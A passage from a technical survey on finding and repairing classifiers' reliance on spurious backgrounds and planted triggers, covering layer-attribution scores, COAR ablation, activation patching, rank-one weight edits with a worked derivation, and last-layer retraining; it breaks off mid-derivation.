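The formula replaces the activation's rate of change at each point with its total change, which gives the same result only if the activation changes at a constant rate along the path. For a toy network with $h = x^2$ and $f = h^2$, moving $x$ from 0 to 1 changes the output by 1, but the formula attributes only 2/3. The attribution also doesn't exactly match the output change for a convolution inside a ResNet block, because a skip connection carries part of the signal around it. To save time, Yang and colleagues approximate the integral with two points, which adds some error.

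The next step links the attributions to the edit. A rank-one edit changes a layer's weights from $W$ to $W + \Lambda(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}$. Here $k^*$ is the layer's input for the corrupted picture, $C$ summarises the inputs the layer normally receives, and $\Lambda$ is the vector that the edit has to find. If a small edit of size $\eta$ at layer $l$ reduces the gap between the two predictions by about $\eta G_l$, the best layer to edit is the one with the largest $G_l$. Yang and colleagues estimate it by

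$$\hat{G}_l = \big\lVert M^l (C^{-1}k^*)^{\top} \big\rVert_F, \qquad l^* = \arg\max_l \hat{G}_l,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries.

Yang and colleagues describe this step as a projection onto the edit direction. For two vectors, however, the norm equals $\lVert M^l\rVert \cdot \lVert C^{-1}k^*\rVert$, so it depends on their lengths and not on their alignment. Another version, in their supplement, accounts for direction by multiplying the attributions by $C^{-1/2}$. The norm also makes scores less comparable between layers. If $n$ equal attributions add up to $T$, their norm is $T/\sqrt{n}$, so a layer that spreads the same total over more activations gets a lower score.

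The derivation is therefore only a loose justification, and the experiments matter more. Yang and colleagues edited eight layers of ResNet-18 networks one at a time, on CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet. Some networks had a backdoor, a planted pattern that triggers a wrong label, while others had learned to associate a pattern with the correct class. The best layer to edit and the ranking of the others changed with both the dataset and the kind of fault.

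In their supplement, they also tested the score directly. They trained 12 networks, edited each candidate layer separately, and checked where the layer with the best result stood in the score's ranking.

| Network | Networks tested | Candidate layers | Best layer ranked first | Best layer in top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 5 | 8 | 80% | 100% |
| ResNet-34 | 5 | 16 | 80% | 80% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 2 | 12 | 50% | 100% |

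The score found the best layer in 9 of the 12 networks, while random choice would have found it in about one. This is good evidence that the score works for the faults tested, although with so few networks its true success rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 95%. Those faults were logos and coloured patches, which are compact and look the same in every picture. Forests and lakes are spread out and vary between pictures, so the score may do worse on backgrounds.

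### COAR

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, developed COAR, a method that estimates how ablating (switching off) a given set of components would change a prediction. It needs neither gradients nor exemplar pairs. In a ResNet, each component is one convolution filter, and ablating it means setting its weights to zero.

COAR first ablates a random 5% of a ResNet-50's filters, runs the picture through the damaged network and records the margin between the correct class and the strongest wrong one. It does this 100,000 times with different random subsets. It then fits a linear model to the results,

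$$\text{margin} \approx b + \sum_{i\,\text{not ablated}} w_i,$$

so that $w_i$ estimates how much filter $i$ contributes to the margin on that picture. A negative $w_i$ means that the model would do better without the filter.

A sum of separate contributions predicted the effects of new ablations fairly well, though it is a crude model of a deep network. On ImageNet, the correlation between predicted and measured margins was 0.65 for the ResNet-50. Ablating one filter at a time, which takes less compute, gave a correlation of 0.34, probably because filters can compensate for each other when only one is missing.

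Shah and colleagues also tested how well two older measures based on integrated gradients predict the effect of deleting over a thousand random filters, and both had correlations of about zero on this network. The layer score of Yang and colleagues is closely related to those measures, but it did well at the very different task of choosing one of eight layers for a small edit.

To edit the model, COAR compares the contributions of each filter on two sets of pictures. The target set $S_T$ contains pictures whose predictions should change, and the reference set $S_R$ contains pictures whose predictions should stay the same. Each filter gets a $t$-statistic,

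$$\tau_i = \frac{\mu_i(S_T) - \mu_i(S_R)}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2(S_T)/|S_T| + \sigma_i^2(S_R)/|S_R|}},$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i^2$ are the mean and variance of $w_i$ in each set. To improve the model on the target pictures, the edit ablates the $k$ filters with the most negative values. The owner chooses $k$, for example by cross-validation.

On Waterbirds, Shah and colleagues started with a ResNet-50 that had 87% accuracy overall and 64% on its worst group. Ablating 210 filters, or 0.9% of the total, raised worst-group accuracy to 83%. Average accuracy didn't fall, whether they averaged over pictures or over groups. The edit needed only 20 training pictures from each group and no further training. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, ablating 26 filters raised worst-group accuracy from 47% to 85% but lowered overall accuracy by 5 points.

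A general shift towards predicting "waterbird" is unlikely to explain most of the gain on Waterbirds. Such a shift would have caused more errors on landbirds, which make up 78% of the test set, but average accuracy did not fall much.

Shah and colleagues ran a stronger test of reliance by training a network with a blue square on half of its aeroplane pictures. Adding the square to test pictures lowered accuracy from 89% to 37%. They used ten pairs of example pictures, one with the square and one without, to choose 25 components to ablate. Ablating these components raised accuracy on pictures with the square to 84%. The correlation between the model's outputs on the two versions of each picture rose from 0.41 to 0.92, so the square had little effect on the outputs after the edit.

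### Backgrounds that spread through the network

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, used activation patching to find out how late in a network's processing a background can still be removed. They tested a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on Waterbirds and UrbanCars, where both the scene and a nearby object are misleading clues to the type of car.

For each picture $x$ they made a reference version $x'$ with the same object but with the misleading clue removed or replaced. They then ran the original picture and, at one layer at a time, overwrote only the activations at the clue's location with those from the reference run. If $z(x)$ is the score of the originally predicted class and $z_l$ its score after the patch at layer $l$, their measure of "withdrawability" is

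$$W_l = \frac{z(x) - z_l}{z(x) - z(x')}.$$

A value of 1 means the patch undoes the clue's whole effect, and 0 means it undoes none of it. A second measure was the share of the difference between the two runs that was still at the clue's original location.

That share fell first in about 80% to 88% of cases, when the clue had begun to spread but patching its original location still worked. Deeper in the network, the patch stopped working and, in 86% to 93% of cases, stayed ineffective for several layers in a row, which Wang and Lu call lock-in. On Waterbirds, lock-in means that information about the water has reached the activations at the bird's position or the class token, so replacing the activations at the water's position no longer helps. Similarly, in the counting transformers, patches at an object's position lost their effect in the last layers.

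The median depth of lock-in was between 57% and 66% of the way through the network, but the depth varied considerably from picture to picture. For the ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, the middle half of the pictures had lock-in depths from 54% to 69%.

Wang and Lu then built Evidence Reset, a repair that chooses a layer separately for each picture. One small trained network picks the layer, and another replaces the activations at the clue's location with an estimate of what they would have been without it. The original classifier stays frozen, but the method requires a mask of the clue for every new picture.

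| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired model | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Reset at the best fixed layer | 91.4 | 73.9 |
| Reset at a layer chosen for each picture | 93.8 | 77.3 |
| Reset at the layer that exact patching selects | 94.8 | 79.1 |

These results make it hard to identify a single layer as responsible for background reliance. Background information enters with the pixels and passes through every layer, and the best layer at which to intercept it depends on the image. Resetting at a random layer also achieved about 70% of the possible gain without any localisation. Averaged over both datasets, it gave 79.7%, compared with about 62% for the unrepaired model and 87.0% for the ideal layer.

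A repair made after lock-in can still correct many answers, but it can leave much of the background's influence in place. Wang and Lu also tested a method that retrains only the final layer, long after lock-in, and it reached 89.8% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group. However, its predictions depended much more on the background than Evidence Reset's did. It left 61% of the original model's distance from the background-free prediction, while Evidence Reset left 14%.

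### Needs and costs

Patching needs good exemplar pairs, while COAR replaces them with a very large number of runs.

| Method | What the owner must supply | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Exemplar pairs | One run per component and pair |
| Attribution patching | Exemplar pairs | One backward pass per pair for all components |
| Layer score of Yang and colleagues | One exemplar pair and typical inputs for each layer | Gradients at two points on the path |
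| COAR, by Shah and colleagues | Pictures to change and pictures to leave alone | About 100,000 runs per picture for a ResNet-50 |
| Layer scan of Wang and Lu | Exemplar pairs and a mask of the background | One run per layer and pair |

At that rate, COAR would take 8 million runs for the 80 pictures used in the Waterbirds edit. Shah and colleagues found that COAR still beat the simpler methods with half to a fifth as many runs.

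### Activations outside their normal range

All of these methods can put a network into a state that no real picture would produce, and its response may then be poor evidence of how it normally works. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that such states are almost unavoidable when patching individual neurons. Suppose the normal activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius $r$ around zero. One picture gives the activations $(r, 0)$ and another gives $(0, r)$. Copying the first neuron's value from the first picture into the second gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc because it is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre. Patching is guaranteed to stay within the normal activations only if they fill a box aligned with the neurons' axes.

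A patch can push activations outside their normal range without doing harm. If the next layer's weights are $W$ and the patch adds a deviation $v$ with $Wv = 0$, the layer's output doesn't change. In other cases, the unusual activations may switch on a pathway that is inactive on real pictures, and the patch can then produce the answer the researcher expected for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues built small examples of this. They also found shifts away from normal activations in three common kinds of intervention on real models, though they caution that this doesn't by itself invalidate the methods.

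The risk takes a different form in each method. COAR sets filters to zero, and Shah and colleagues note that this systematically shifts later activations instead of simply removing a component. Mean ablation replaces each component's output with its average, but a combination of averages may still be unusual. Yang and colleagues use a path of blended images, such as a bird in front of a half-transparent forest over a half-transparent lake. Wang and Lu take replacement activations from a real run on a matched picture, which is safer, but the activations around the patched region still come from a different run.

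One useful check is to patch in activations from a second picture with the same kind of background. If this also changes the answer a lot, the disruption from patching probably causes part of the measured effect.

### Whether to edit where the fault is found

The main challenge to the intuition that an edit should go where the fault is comes from research on language models. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts that the language model GPT-J completes correctly. They located each fact by causal tracing, which adds noise to the name of the fact's subject and then patches clean activations back in. They then used ROME, a rank-one editing method, to replace each fact with a false one by editing different layers, and checked whether edits worked better where tracing had found the fact.

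The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. At the layer ROME edits by default, edits worked slightly worse on facts with a stronger tracing effect (correlation −0.13).

Tracing may have predicted little about ROME's success because average success was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which left little variation to predict. But they also used several editing methods to erase facts, strengthen them and restore them from noisy input. In those tests, the layer alone explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much more to predict, yet tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. They suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers have contributed. The same could happen in vision transformers and ResNets, which also add up the contributions of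 their layers.

A successful edit doesn't prove that the fault was in the edited component. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) used probes to pick 16 of a language model's 1,024 attention heads as the likely location of truthfulness. A simple edit worked far better on these heads than on random ones, but when they optimised the edit for each location, random heads often worked just as well. Editing a single head matched fine-tuning that wasn't restricted to chosen heads for five of the 24 heads they chose at random.

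One of COAR's results raises the same doubt for vision. Shah and colleagues could correct each of a ResNet-50's errors on the ImageNet validation set separately by ablating a few filters, with a median loss of about 0.2 points of overall accuracy. It is unlikely that each of these roughly 12,300 errors has its own faulty filters. More probably, a network has so many filters that ablating some small set of them can change its prediction on almost any image.

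Other vision evidence is more favourable to localisation. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) finds that shallow layers contribute mostly by encoding the misleading feature, and deep layers by losing the features that define the class. Its measurements predicted the success of some, but not all, interventions on particular layers, such as freezing them. Yang and colleagues provide more direct evidence with 9 correct choices out of 12, as do Wang and Lu, who gained an advantage of 2.4 to 3.4 points by choosing a layer for each picture.

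These results conflict with those of Hase and colleagues less than they seem to. Causal tracing measures where information is present, whereas these three methods each test nearly the same change that the repair will make. Yang and colleagues' score estimates how much a particular edit would help at each layer, COAR measures the effect of ablation and then edits by ablation, and Wang and Lu choose layers by patching and then repair by something very similar. Such a method can be a good guide to editing even if it doesn't reveal where the fault "is".

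An owner should therefore choose a localisation method that resembles the planned edit and use it to make a shortlist. In the test by Yang and colleagues, the best layer was among the top three in 11 of 12 networks. The owner can make the same edit at each shortlisted layer, at the last convolutional layer (the usual default), and at a few random layers. The owner can then compare the results on exemplar pairs that were not used to choose the layers. If the random layers do as well as the shortlisted ones, localisation has not helped, and the owner can choose whichever layer gives the fewest side effects.

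## Rewriting one layer with a rank-one update

A rank-one update changes one layer's weights so that a chosen input produces a new output, while the layer's outputs for other inputs change as little as possible. The model's owner specifies the change with an exemplar pair, such as a vehicle on a snowy road and the same vehicle on asphalt. With this pair, the edit makes the layer respond to the snow as it already responds to the asphalt.

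The method comes from image generation. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (Bau, Liu and colleagues, 2020) used it to edit a network that generates images of churches, so that the images showed trees growing out of the towers. Santurkar and colleagues then applied it to classifiers, and Yang and colleagues developed it into a repair for spurious correlations.

### A layer as a memory

The simplest layer multiplies its input $k$ by a weight matrix $W$ and outputs $v = Wk$. Bau and colleagues treat such a layer as a memory, with the input as a key and the output as the value that belongs to it. If all keys have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the matrix

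$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}$$

returns every value exactly. Multiplying it by $k_j$ leaves only $v_j$, because $k_i^{\top}k_j = 0$ for all the other keys.

A trained layer receives far more keys than it has dimensions, so it can't return every value exactly. The derivation assumes that training has found the best compromise, which is the $W$ that minimises $\sum_i \lVert v_i - Wk_i \rVert^2$. If the columns of $K$ are the keys and the columns of $V$ are the values, this $W$ satisfies

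$$WKK^{\top} = VK^{\top}.$$

The matrix $C = KK^{\top}$ is large along common input directions and small along rare ones.

A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every location in the image, and each location has its own key. Rewriting a key should therefore change the layer's response to that key wherever it appears. Yang and colleagues tested this on a network with a backdoor, using a single picture with the trigger at the bottom right. After the edit, the trigger's success rate fell from 99.7% to 6.4% at that position and from over 99% to about 9% at three other positions.

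### Deriving the update

Let $k^*$ be the key to rewrite and $v^*$ its new value. The edited weights $W'$ should keep the old errors as small as possible while returning the new value exactly:

$$\min_{W'} \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert W'K - V \rVert_F^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad W'k^* = v^*.$$

A vector of Lagrange multipliers $\Lambda$ enforces the constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to $W'$ to zero gives

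$$W'C = VK^{\top} + \Lambda k^{*\top}.$$

The original weights satisfy $WC = VK^{\top}$. Subtracting this equation and multiplying by $C^{-1}$ gives

$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}.$$

The added matrix is the outer product of two vectors, so it has rank one. Its direction on the input side, $C^{-1}k^*$, depends only on the key and on the layer's usual inputs. Substituting the update into $W'k^* = v^*$ gives the other vector:

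$$\Lambda = \frac{v^* - Wk^*}{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k^*}.$$

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses this closed form in ROME, the language-model editor that Hase and colleagues later tested.

The formula also gives the side effect on any other key $k$:

$$W'k - Wk = (v^* - Wk^*)\,\frac{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k}{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k^*}.$$

Every output moves along the same line, and the fraction determines how far. The fraction is 1 for $k^*$ and 0 for keys that are orthogonal to $k^*$ once $C^{-1}$ has reduced the weight of common directions.

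### A two-dimensional example

For example, a layer that copies its input has $W = I$. If $C = \mathrm{diag}(4, 1)$, the first direction is common and the second is rare. The edit should map $k^* = (1, 1)$ to $v^* = (0, 1)$.

1. The input direction is $C^{-1}k^* = (0.25, 1)$.
2. The required change in output is $v^* - Wk^* = (-1, 0)$.
3. The denominator is $k^{*\top}C^{-1}k^* = 0.25 + 1 = 1.25$, so $\Lambda = (-0.8, 0)$.
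4. The new weights are

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -0.8 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & -0.8 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The edited layer maps $(1, 1)$ to $(0, 1)$, as required. The edit also shifts the output for the common key $(1, 0)$ by 0.2, to $(0.8, 0)$, and the output for the rare key $(0, 1)$ by 0.8, to $(-0.8, 1)$.

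Without $C$, the edit would shift both keys by 0.5. Weighted by how common the keys are, the added squared error would be $4 \times 0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 1.25$, compared with $4 \times 0.2^2 + 0.8^2 = 0.8$ for the constrained update. In general, the smallest possible added error is

$$\frac{\lVert v^* - Wk^* \rVert^2}{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k^*}.$$

For the same change in output, the penalty would therefore be 4 for rewriting the common key $(1, 0)$ and 1 for rewriting the rare key $(0, 1)$.

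This causes two problems for background repair. A model usually relies on backgrounds that were common in training, such as water behind ducks, and the keys for those backgrounds are hard to rewrite. The update also protects common inputs more than rare ones, but the pictures on which the model most needs repair, such as waterbirds on land, are rare. A model owner with enough pictures could reduce the second problem by calculating $C$ from a set with balanced groups.

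### Applying it to a real layer

The closed form holds only for a linear layer, but real layers usually include normalisation and a ReLU. Bau and colleagues therefore keep the direction $C^{-1}k^*$ and use gradient descent to find the $\Lambda$ that minimises the distance between $v^*$ and the layer's actual output. In practice, they update all the layer's weights and project the total change back onto this direction every ten steps.

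A snowy road also covers many locations, each with a slightly different key. Santurkar and colleagues replace $k^*$ in the formula with the single direction that best represents all these keys, their top eigenvector. This works well only if the keys are similar. Most of the edits that Bau and colleagues illustrate needed one direction, but removing spectacles from faces took three, and reducing the trees in front of buildings took ten. Forests and lakes may also need several directions because their appearance varies widely.

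Residual networks need another adjustment, because a skip connection can weaken or cancel an edit inside a block. Santurkar and colleagues edit only the last convolution in each block and count the skip connection as part of the layer's output.

### Mapping snow to road

Santurkar and colleagues tested the method on VGG16, an older convolutional network that they trained on ImageNet. They made one exemplar pair by marking the road in a photograph of a police van and covering it with a snow texture. The edit then had three steps:

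1. Run the snowy version and record the inputs to the last convolutional layer. These are the keys.
2. Run the original and record the outputs of the same layer. These are the values.
3. Optimise a rank-one change to the layer so that the snowy keys produce the original values.

The edit uses no class labels and takes little more than a minute to run, but estimating $C$ requires many ordinary images. Santurkar and colleagues used the whole test set for this.

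The researchers tested the edited network on real photographs of seven other classes in snow, including fire trucks, school buses and motor scooters. The original network had classified one scooter as a snowmobile and one car wheel as a snowplough. The edit corrected both errors and improved accuracy across several classes, although it was made using only a police van. There were only about 20 photographs per class, and nine for traffic lights, so one photograph changes a class's accuracy by at least 5 points. The consistent improvement across classes is therefore better evidence than the size of the improvement in any one class.

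Fine-tuning on the same exemplar did not help. Santurkar and colleagues tried a local version, which trains only the chosen layer, and a global version, which also trains every layer after it. Both train the network to label the snowy police van correctly, which it can learn to do without changing how it treats snow on other vehicles.

A larger synthetic test confirmed the difference. Segmentation models found features such as roads, grass and sea in ImageNet and Places, and style transfer gave them new textures such as snow or graffiti. For each combination of feature and texture, the researchers edited the network with a few exemplars from one class and measured

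$$\text{errors corrected} = \frac{N_{\text{before}} - N_{\text{after}}}{N_{\text{before}}},$$

where $N$ is the number of errors on altered pictures that the network had classified correctly before the alteration. With only three exemplars, editing often removed more than 20% of the errors in other classes, including errors caused by different versions of the texture. Fine-tuning corrected errors in the exemplars' own class but usually caused more errors than it fixed in the others.

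In these tests, Santurkar and colleagues accepted only settings that lowered overall test accuracy by at most 0.25%. If no setting met the limit, they left the network unedited. They chose the layer and the training settings on 30% of the altered pictures, so the full procedure used many more than three examples. The test on photographs of vehicles in snow is fairer in this respect, because its settings came from the synthetic study.

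### Side effects and strength

Snow is useful evidence for some classes, such as "ski", so an edit that makes the model treat snow as road could reduce accuracy on them. Santurkar and colleagues found 246 ImageNet test pictures that contained snow. The edit lowered accuracy on these pictures from 92.27% to 91.05%, a net loss of three correct predictions. The drop is small, but with so few pictures the true loss could plausibly be as high as 3.5%. They also warn against this edit when a model can't recognise some classes without snow.

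The owner can limit the damage by applying only part of the edit. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of Edited Neural Networks*, measured what happens when the weights move gradually from $W$ to $W'$:

$$W_\alpha = (1-\alpha)W + \alpha W', \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

As $\alpha$ increased, accuracy on the edited task generally rose and ImageNet accuracy fell. A partial edit kept more ImageNet accuracy than a straight-line trade-off would. The linear theory suggests this is because an edit at half strength moves the output for $k^*$ half as far but adds only a quarter as much squared error. In the two-dimensional example, the added squared error falls from 0.8 to 0.2.

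Brown and colleagues also tested edited networks on pictures with added blur, noise and similar damage. Every editing method they tried made the networks less robust, although methods that changed fewer weights tended to do less harm.

They also questioned the importance of the special direction $C^{-1}k^*$. A simpler method, which trains any low-rank change $UV^{\top}$ to match the layer's outputs, was competitive with the full procedure, so they concluded that the limit on rank accounts for much of the method's success. Santurkar and colleagues similarly found that removing the limit made editing much less effective, probably because the network overfitted the few exemplars. However, the simpler method did worse on damaged versions of the edited task, so the calculated direction may still help.

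### Replacing a background is not ignoring it

After the snow edit, the network can still use roads, now including snowy ones, as evidence for vehicles. A similar edit to a Waterbirds model could map forest to water. The model would then distinguish the two scenes less well, but it would process every bird as if it were over water, which would bias its predictions towards "waterbird".

Santurkar and colleagues came closer to removing a feature in an experiment with CLIP. A piece of paper with the word "iPod" on it made CLIP misclassify household objects as iPods. They used one exemplar to map the written word to blank paper, which corrected the errors on all six test objects. Global fine-tuning also corrected most of the errors, but the network then associated the word with "teapot", the class of the exemplar, and became worse at recognising real iPods.

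Blank paper is a natural replacement for a word, but a background has no obvious blank version, because every object has to be somewhere. The algebra offers a way round this. Let $k_w$ be the key for water and $k_l$ the key for land. Setting $k^* = k_w - k_l$ and $v^* = 0$ gives

$$W'(k_w - k_l) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad W'k_w = W'k_l.$$

The layer would then give the same output for both keys, without turning either into the other. Santurkar and colleagues didn't test this version. It would cover only one kind of water and one kind of land, and it wouldn't remove background information that earlier layers had already spread to the bird's location.

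### Repeating the edit within an accuracy budget

Yang and colleagues apply the same update to pairs of corrupted and cleaned pictures. They repeat the edit, because the best layer may change once the weights have changed:

1. Measure the gap between the model's outputs for the clean and corrupted pictures.
2. Score the layers and choose the one where an edit should help most.
3. Apply a rank-one update to that layer for a fixed number of training rounds.
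4. Measure the gap again, along with the loss of overall accuracy.
5. Keep the edit if the loss is within the budget, and repeat until the gap is small enough. Otherwise, return the last model that was within the budget.

The loop can run with one cleaned picture, but measuring the loss of accuracy takes a labelled evaluation set.

In the main test, Yang and colleagues pasted a half-transparent Firefox logo onto half of the training pictures in one CIFAR-10 class and 60% of those in one ImageNet class, leaving the labels correct. They trained a ResNet-18 on each dataset and compared its accuracy on test pictures of the affected class with and without the logo. They allowed the edits to lower overall accuracy by up to 7 points.

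In the table, "clean" is accuracy on the affected class without the logo, and "gap" is how much higher that accuracy is with the logo. P-ClArC is an alternative method that projects the logo's direction out of the activations, and A-ClArC is a variant that adds the direction instead.

| Method (cleaned samples) | CIFAR-10 overall | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 gap | ImageNet overall | ImageNet clean | ImageNet gap |
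|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired model | 94.00 | 94.42 | 5.58 | 69.04 | 81.25 | 10.41 |
| Fine-tuning (20) | 93.47 | 88.97 | 10.65 | 68.18 | 64.58 | 10.41 |
| P-ClArC (20) | 88.29 | 16.89 | 0.23 | 66.84 | 8.32 | 2.59 |
| A-ClArC (20) | 92.41 | 76.77 | 2.57 | 67.01 | 75.66 | 6.59 |
| Edit to last convolutional layer (1) | 93.19 | 96.65 | 2.23 | 67.64 | 81.25 | 6.25 |
| Repeated edit (1) | 92.93 | 94.29 | 1.86 | 67.50 | 81.66 | 4.17 |
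| Repeated edit (20) | 93.99 | 94.30 | 0.12 | 68.94 | 81.25 | 2.08 |

With 20 cleaned samples, the repeated edit nearly closed the CIFAR-10 gap and lost almost no accuracy. The ImageNet result is less precise because ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class. The remaining gap of 2.08 points corresponds to about one picture, as does the difference between using 1 sample and 20.

The edits with one sample left small gaps but had a larger side effect than those gaps would lead one to expect. On ImageNet, repairing a fault in a class with 50 validation pictures lowered overall accuracy by 1.54 points, or about 770 of the 50,000 validation pictures. This loss is well within the budget of 7 points but about six times the limit that Santurkar and colleagues set. With 20 samples, the loss was only 0.10 points, so an owner who can clean 20 pictures should do so, even if one is enough to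 reduce the gap.

The gap is a poor measure by itself. On CIFAR-10, P-ClArC had a gap of only 0.23 points because it failed on most pictures in the affected class, with or without the logo. It recognised just 16.89% of the clean ones. Overall accuracy was still 88.29%, since the other nine classes make up most of the test set. These figures come from a rival team's use of P-ClArC with 20 samples, so they are weak evidence against projection methods in general.

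The test can also miss reliance on the logo, because all the pictures come from the class that had the logo in training. The unrepaired CIFAR-10 model already got 94.42% of them right without the logo, so adding the logo could raise accuracy by at most 5.58 points. A more sensitive test would paste the logo onto other classes, as Adebayo and colleagues did with their planted clues.

With 20 cleaned samples, the method also reduced the gap for a second logo, a phoenix, from 2.48 to 0.74 points on CIFAR-10 and from 18.75 to 2.83 points on ImageNet. The method therefore doesn't depend on one particular pattern, though both patterns were compact logos.

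### Coloured patches on skin photographs

Yang and colleagues also repaired a fault they hadn't planted. In ISIC, a collection of skin photographs, some pictures of benign lesions contain coloured patches, and a network can learn to treat the patches as evidence that a lesion is harmless. They cleaned ten pictures by covering the patches with skin from elsewhere in the same picture, then edited an EfficientNet-B4.

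| Method (cleaned samples) | Overall accuracy | Without patches | With patches | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired model | 79.0 | 61.5 | 87.5 | 26.0 |
| Fine-tuning (10) | 79.5 | 62.0 | 83.0 | 21.0 |
| Fine-tuning (20) | 80.5 | 53.0 | 64.5 | 11.5 |
| A-ClArC (20) | 79.5 | 54.5 | 59.5 | 5.0 |
| Edit to last convolutional layer (10) | 79.5 | 60.0 | 64.5 | 4.5 |
| Repeated edit (10) | 80.0 | 61.0 | 62.5 | 1.5 |

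The repeated edit reduced the gap from 26.0 to 1.5 points, almost entirely by lowering accuracy on pictures with patches. That is the right result for this fault, because the patches had been inflating the model's accuracy. But accuracy on pictures without patches hardly changed, so the repaired model is no better at classifying the lesions themselves.

Editing only the last convolutional layer left a gap of 4.5 points, so the advantage of the repeated edit is 3 points. That is about six pictures if each test set contains 200, as the rounding of the accuracies suggests. Some of the advantage may come from being able to edit several layers rather than from choosing a better one.

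### Whether the theory covers backgrounds

Yang and colleagues support their method with two propositions, both of which assume that the model was trained on clean and corrupted pictures. The first concerns the span of the layer's keys, which is the set of all their linear combinations. They argue that a key outside this span would disturb the layer's existing responses, and that training on both kinds of picture avoids this.

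In a linear layer, however, a key outside the span is the easiest kind to rewrite. Let $r$ be the part of $k^*$ that is at right angles to every existing key. The update

$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk^*)\,r^{\top}}{r^{\top}k^*}$$

gives $k^*$ its new value and changes none of the existing responses, because $r^{\top}k = 0$ for every existing key $k$. It could still affect future inputs that resemble $r$. The closed form that Meng and colleagues use also assumes that $C$ is invertible, which is possible only if the existing keys already span the whole space. No key can then be outside it.

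The first proposition is also true almost by definition, since Yang and colleagues include $k^*$ among the keys when they define the span. The second is that training brings the network's internal features for the corrupted picture close to their targets, so the repair doesn't need a large new sample. Its proof assumes that the training loss directly compares these features with their targets. An ordinary classifier is trained only to predict labels, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

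The assumption still matters in practice, because the edit needs a clean picture that is a good target. Removing a logo or a coloured patch produces one. For a waterbird in a forest, the "clean" picture can only show the same bird against another scene, and the choice of scene determines what the edit does. Logos also vary far less than forests and lakes, so successful repairs for logos and patches don't show that the method works on whole backgrounds.

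Yang and colleagues ran one test on whole backgrounds, using ten cleaned samples and a ResNet-34 trained on Waterbirds. They don't describe how they cleaned the samples.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy (%) | Overall accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired model | 62.90 | 87.70 |
| Group DRO | 63.60 | 87.60 |
| Fine-tuning | 63.12 | 86.50 |
| Edit to last convolutional layer | 66.84 | 87.64 |
| Repeated edit | 69.18 | 87.68 |

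The repeated edit gained 6.3 points, or about 40 birds if the worst group was waterbirds on land. That gain is probably more than noise, but the repeated edit's 2.3-point lead over the edit to the last convolutional layer is only about 15 birds. Group DRO, which retrains a model to reduce its worst group's error, is a weak comparison here. Sagawa and colleagues, who introduced it, reported much larger gains with it on Waterbirds.

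Overall accuracy hardly changed, so if it counts every test picture once, the model made about as many new errors in other groups as it corrected in the worst one. Some of the worst group's gain may therefore come from the model predicting "waterbird" more often in general rather than relying less on the background.

Even if the whole gain is real, it is small compared with COAR's 19-point gain on the same dataset. The comparison is rough because COAR used a different network and 80 labelled pictures. Still, after the rank-one edit, the model misclassified almost a third of the pictures in its worst group.

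## Changing the final layer

If some of the features that reach the final layer encode the object and others encode the background, an owner can repair the model by changing the weights that layer gives them. This requires little computation and no search for the right layer. But it only works if a weighted sum of the features can still separate the object from the background.

### Evidence that biased networks still encode the object

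The main evidence comes from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, which trained ResNet-50 networks on several versions of Waterbirds, then tested them on normal pictures and on the same birds against a plain grey background.

| Backgrounds in training | Worst-group accuracy, normal pictures (%) | Worst-group accuracy, grey backgrounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
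| 50% match the bird | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% match the bird | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% match the bird | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Plain grey | 75.2 | 95.5 |

The network that had never seen a mismatched picture did very badly on normal pictures. But with the backgrounds removed, it recognised the birds almost as well as a network trained only on birds against a grey background.

The networks trained to name the scene instead of the bird showed the same pattern. With 95% matching pictures, their worst-group accuracy was 77.4% on normal pictures and 93.1% on scenes without birds.

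A repair also needs the two kinds of information to stay separate when both are in the picture. The researchers found that a class score on a full picture was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. If the features themselves add up in this way, then

$$w \cdot h(o, b) \approx w \cdot h_o + w \cdot h_b,$$

and the final layer only needs weights $w$ for which $w \cdot h_b$ is the same for every background. The experiment showed this additivity only for the scores, under the original weights. That is weaker evidence, because features can interact in ways that the original weights hide.

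### Deep feature reweighting

The repair that the researchers built on this finding is deep feature reweighting (DFR). It discards the final layer and fits a new one on pictures in which the background doesn't predict the label:

1. Run the frozen network on labelled pictures that it didn't see in training, and save their feature vectors.
2. Keep every picture from the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each other group.
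3. Rescale each feature to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
4. Fit a logistic regression with a penalty on the size of the weights.
5. Repeat with ten random draws and average the resulting weights.

For two classes labelled $y_i = \pm 1$ and rescaled features $z_i$, the fourth step minimises

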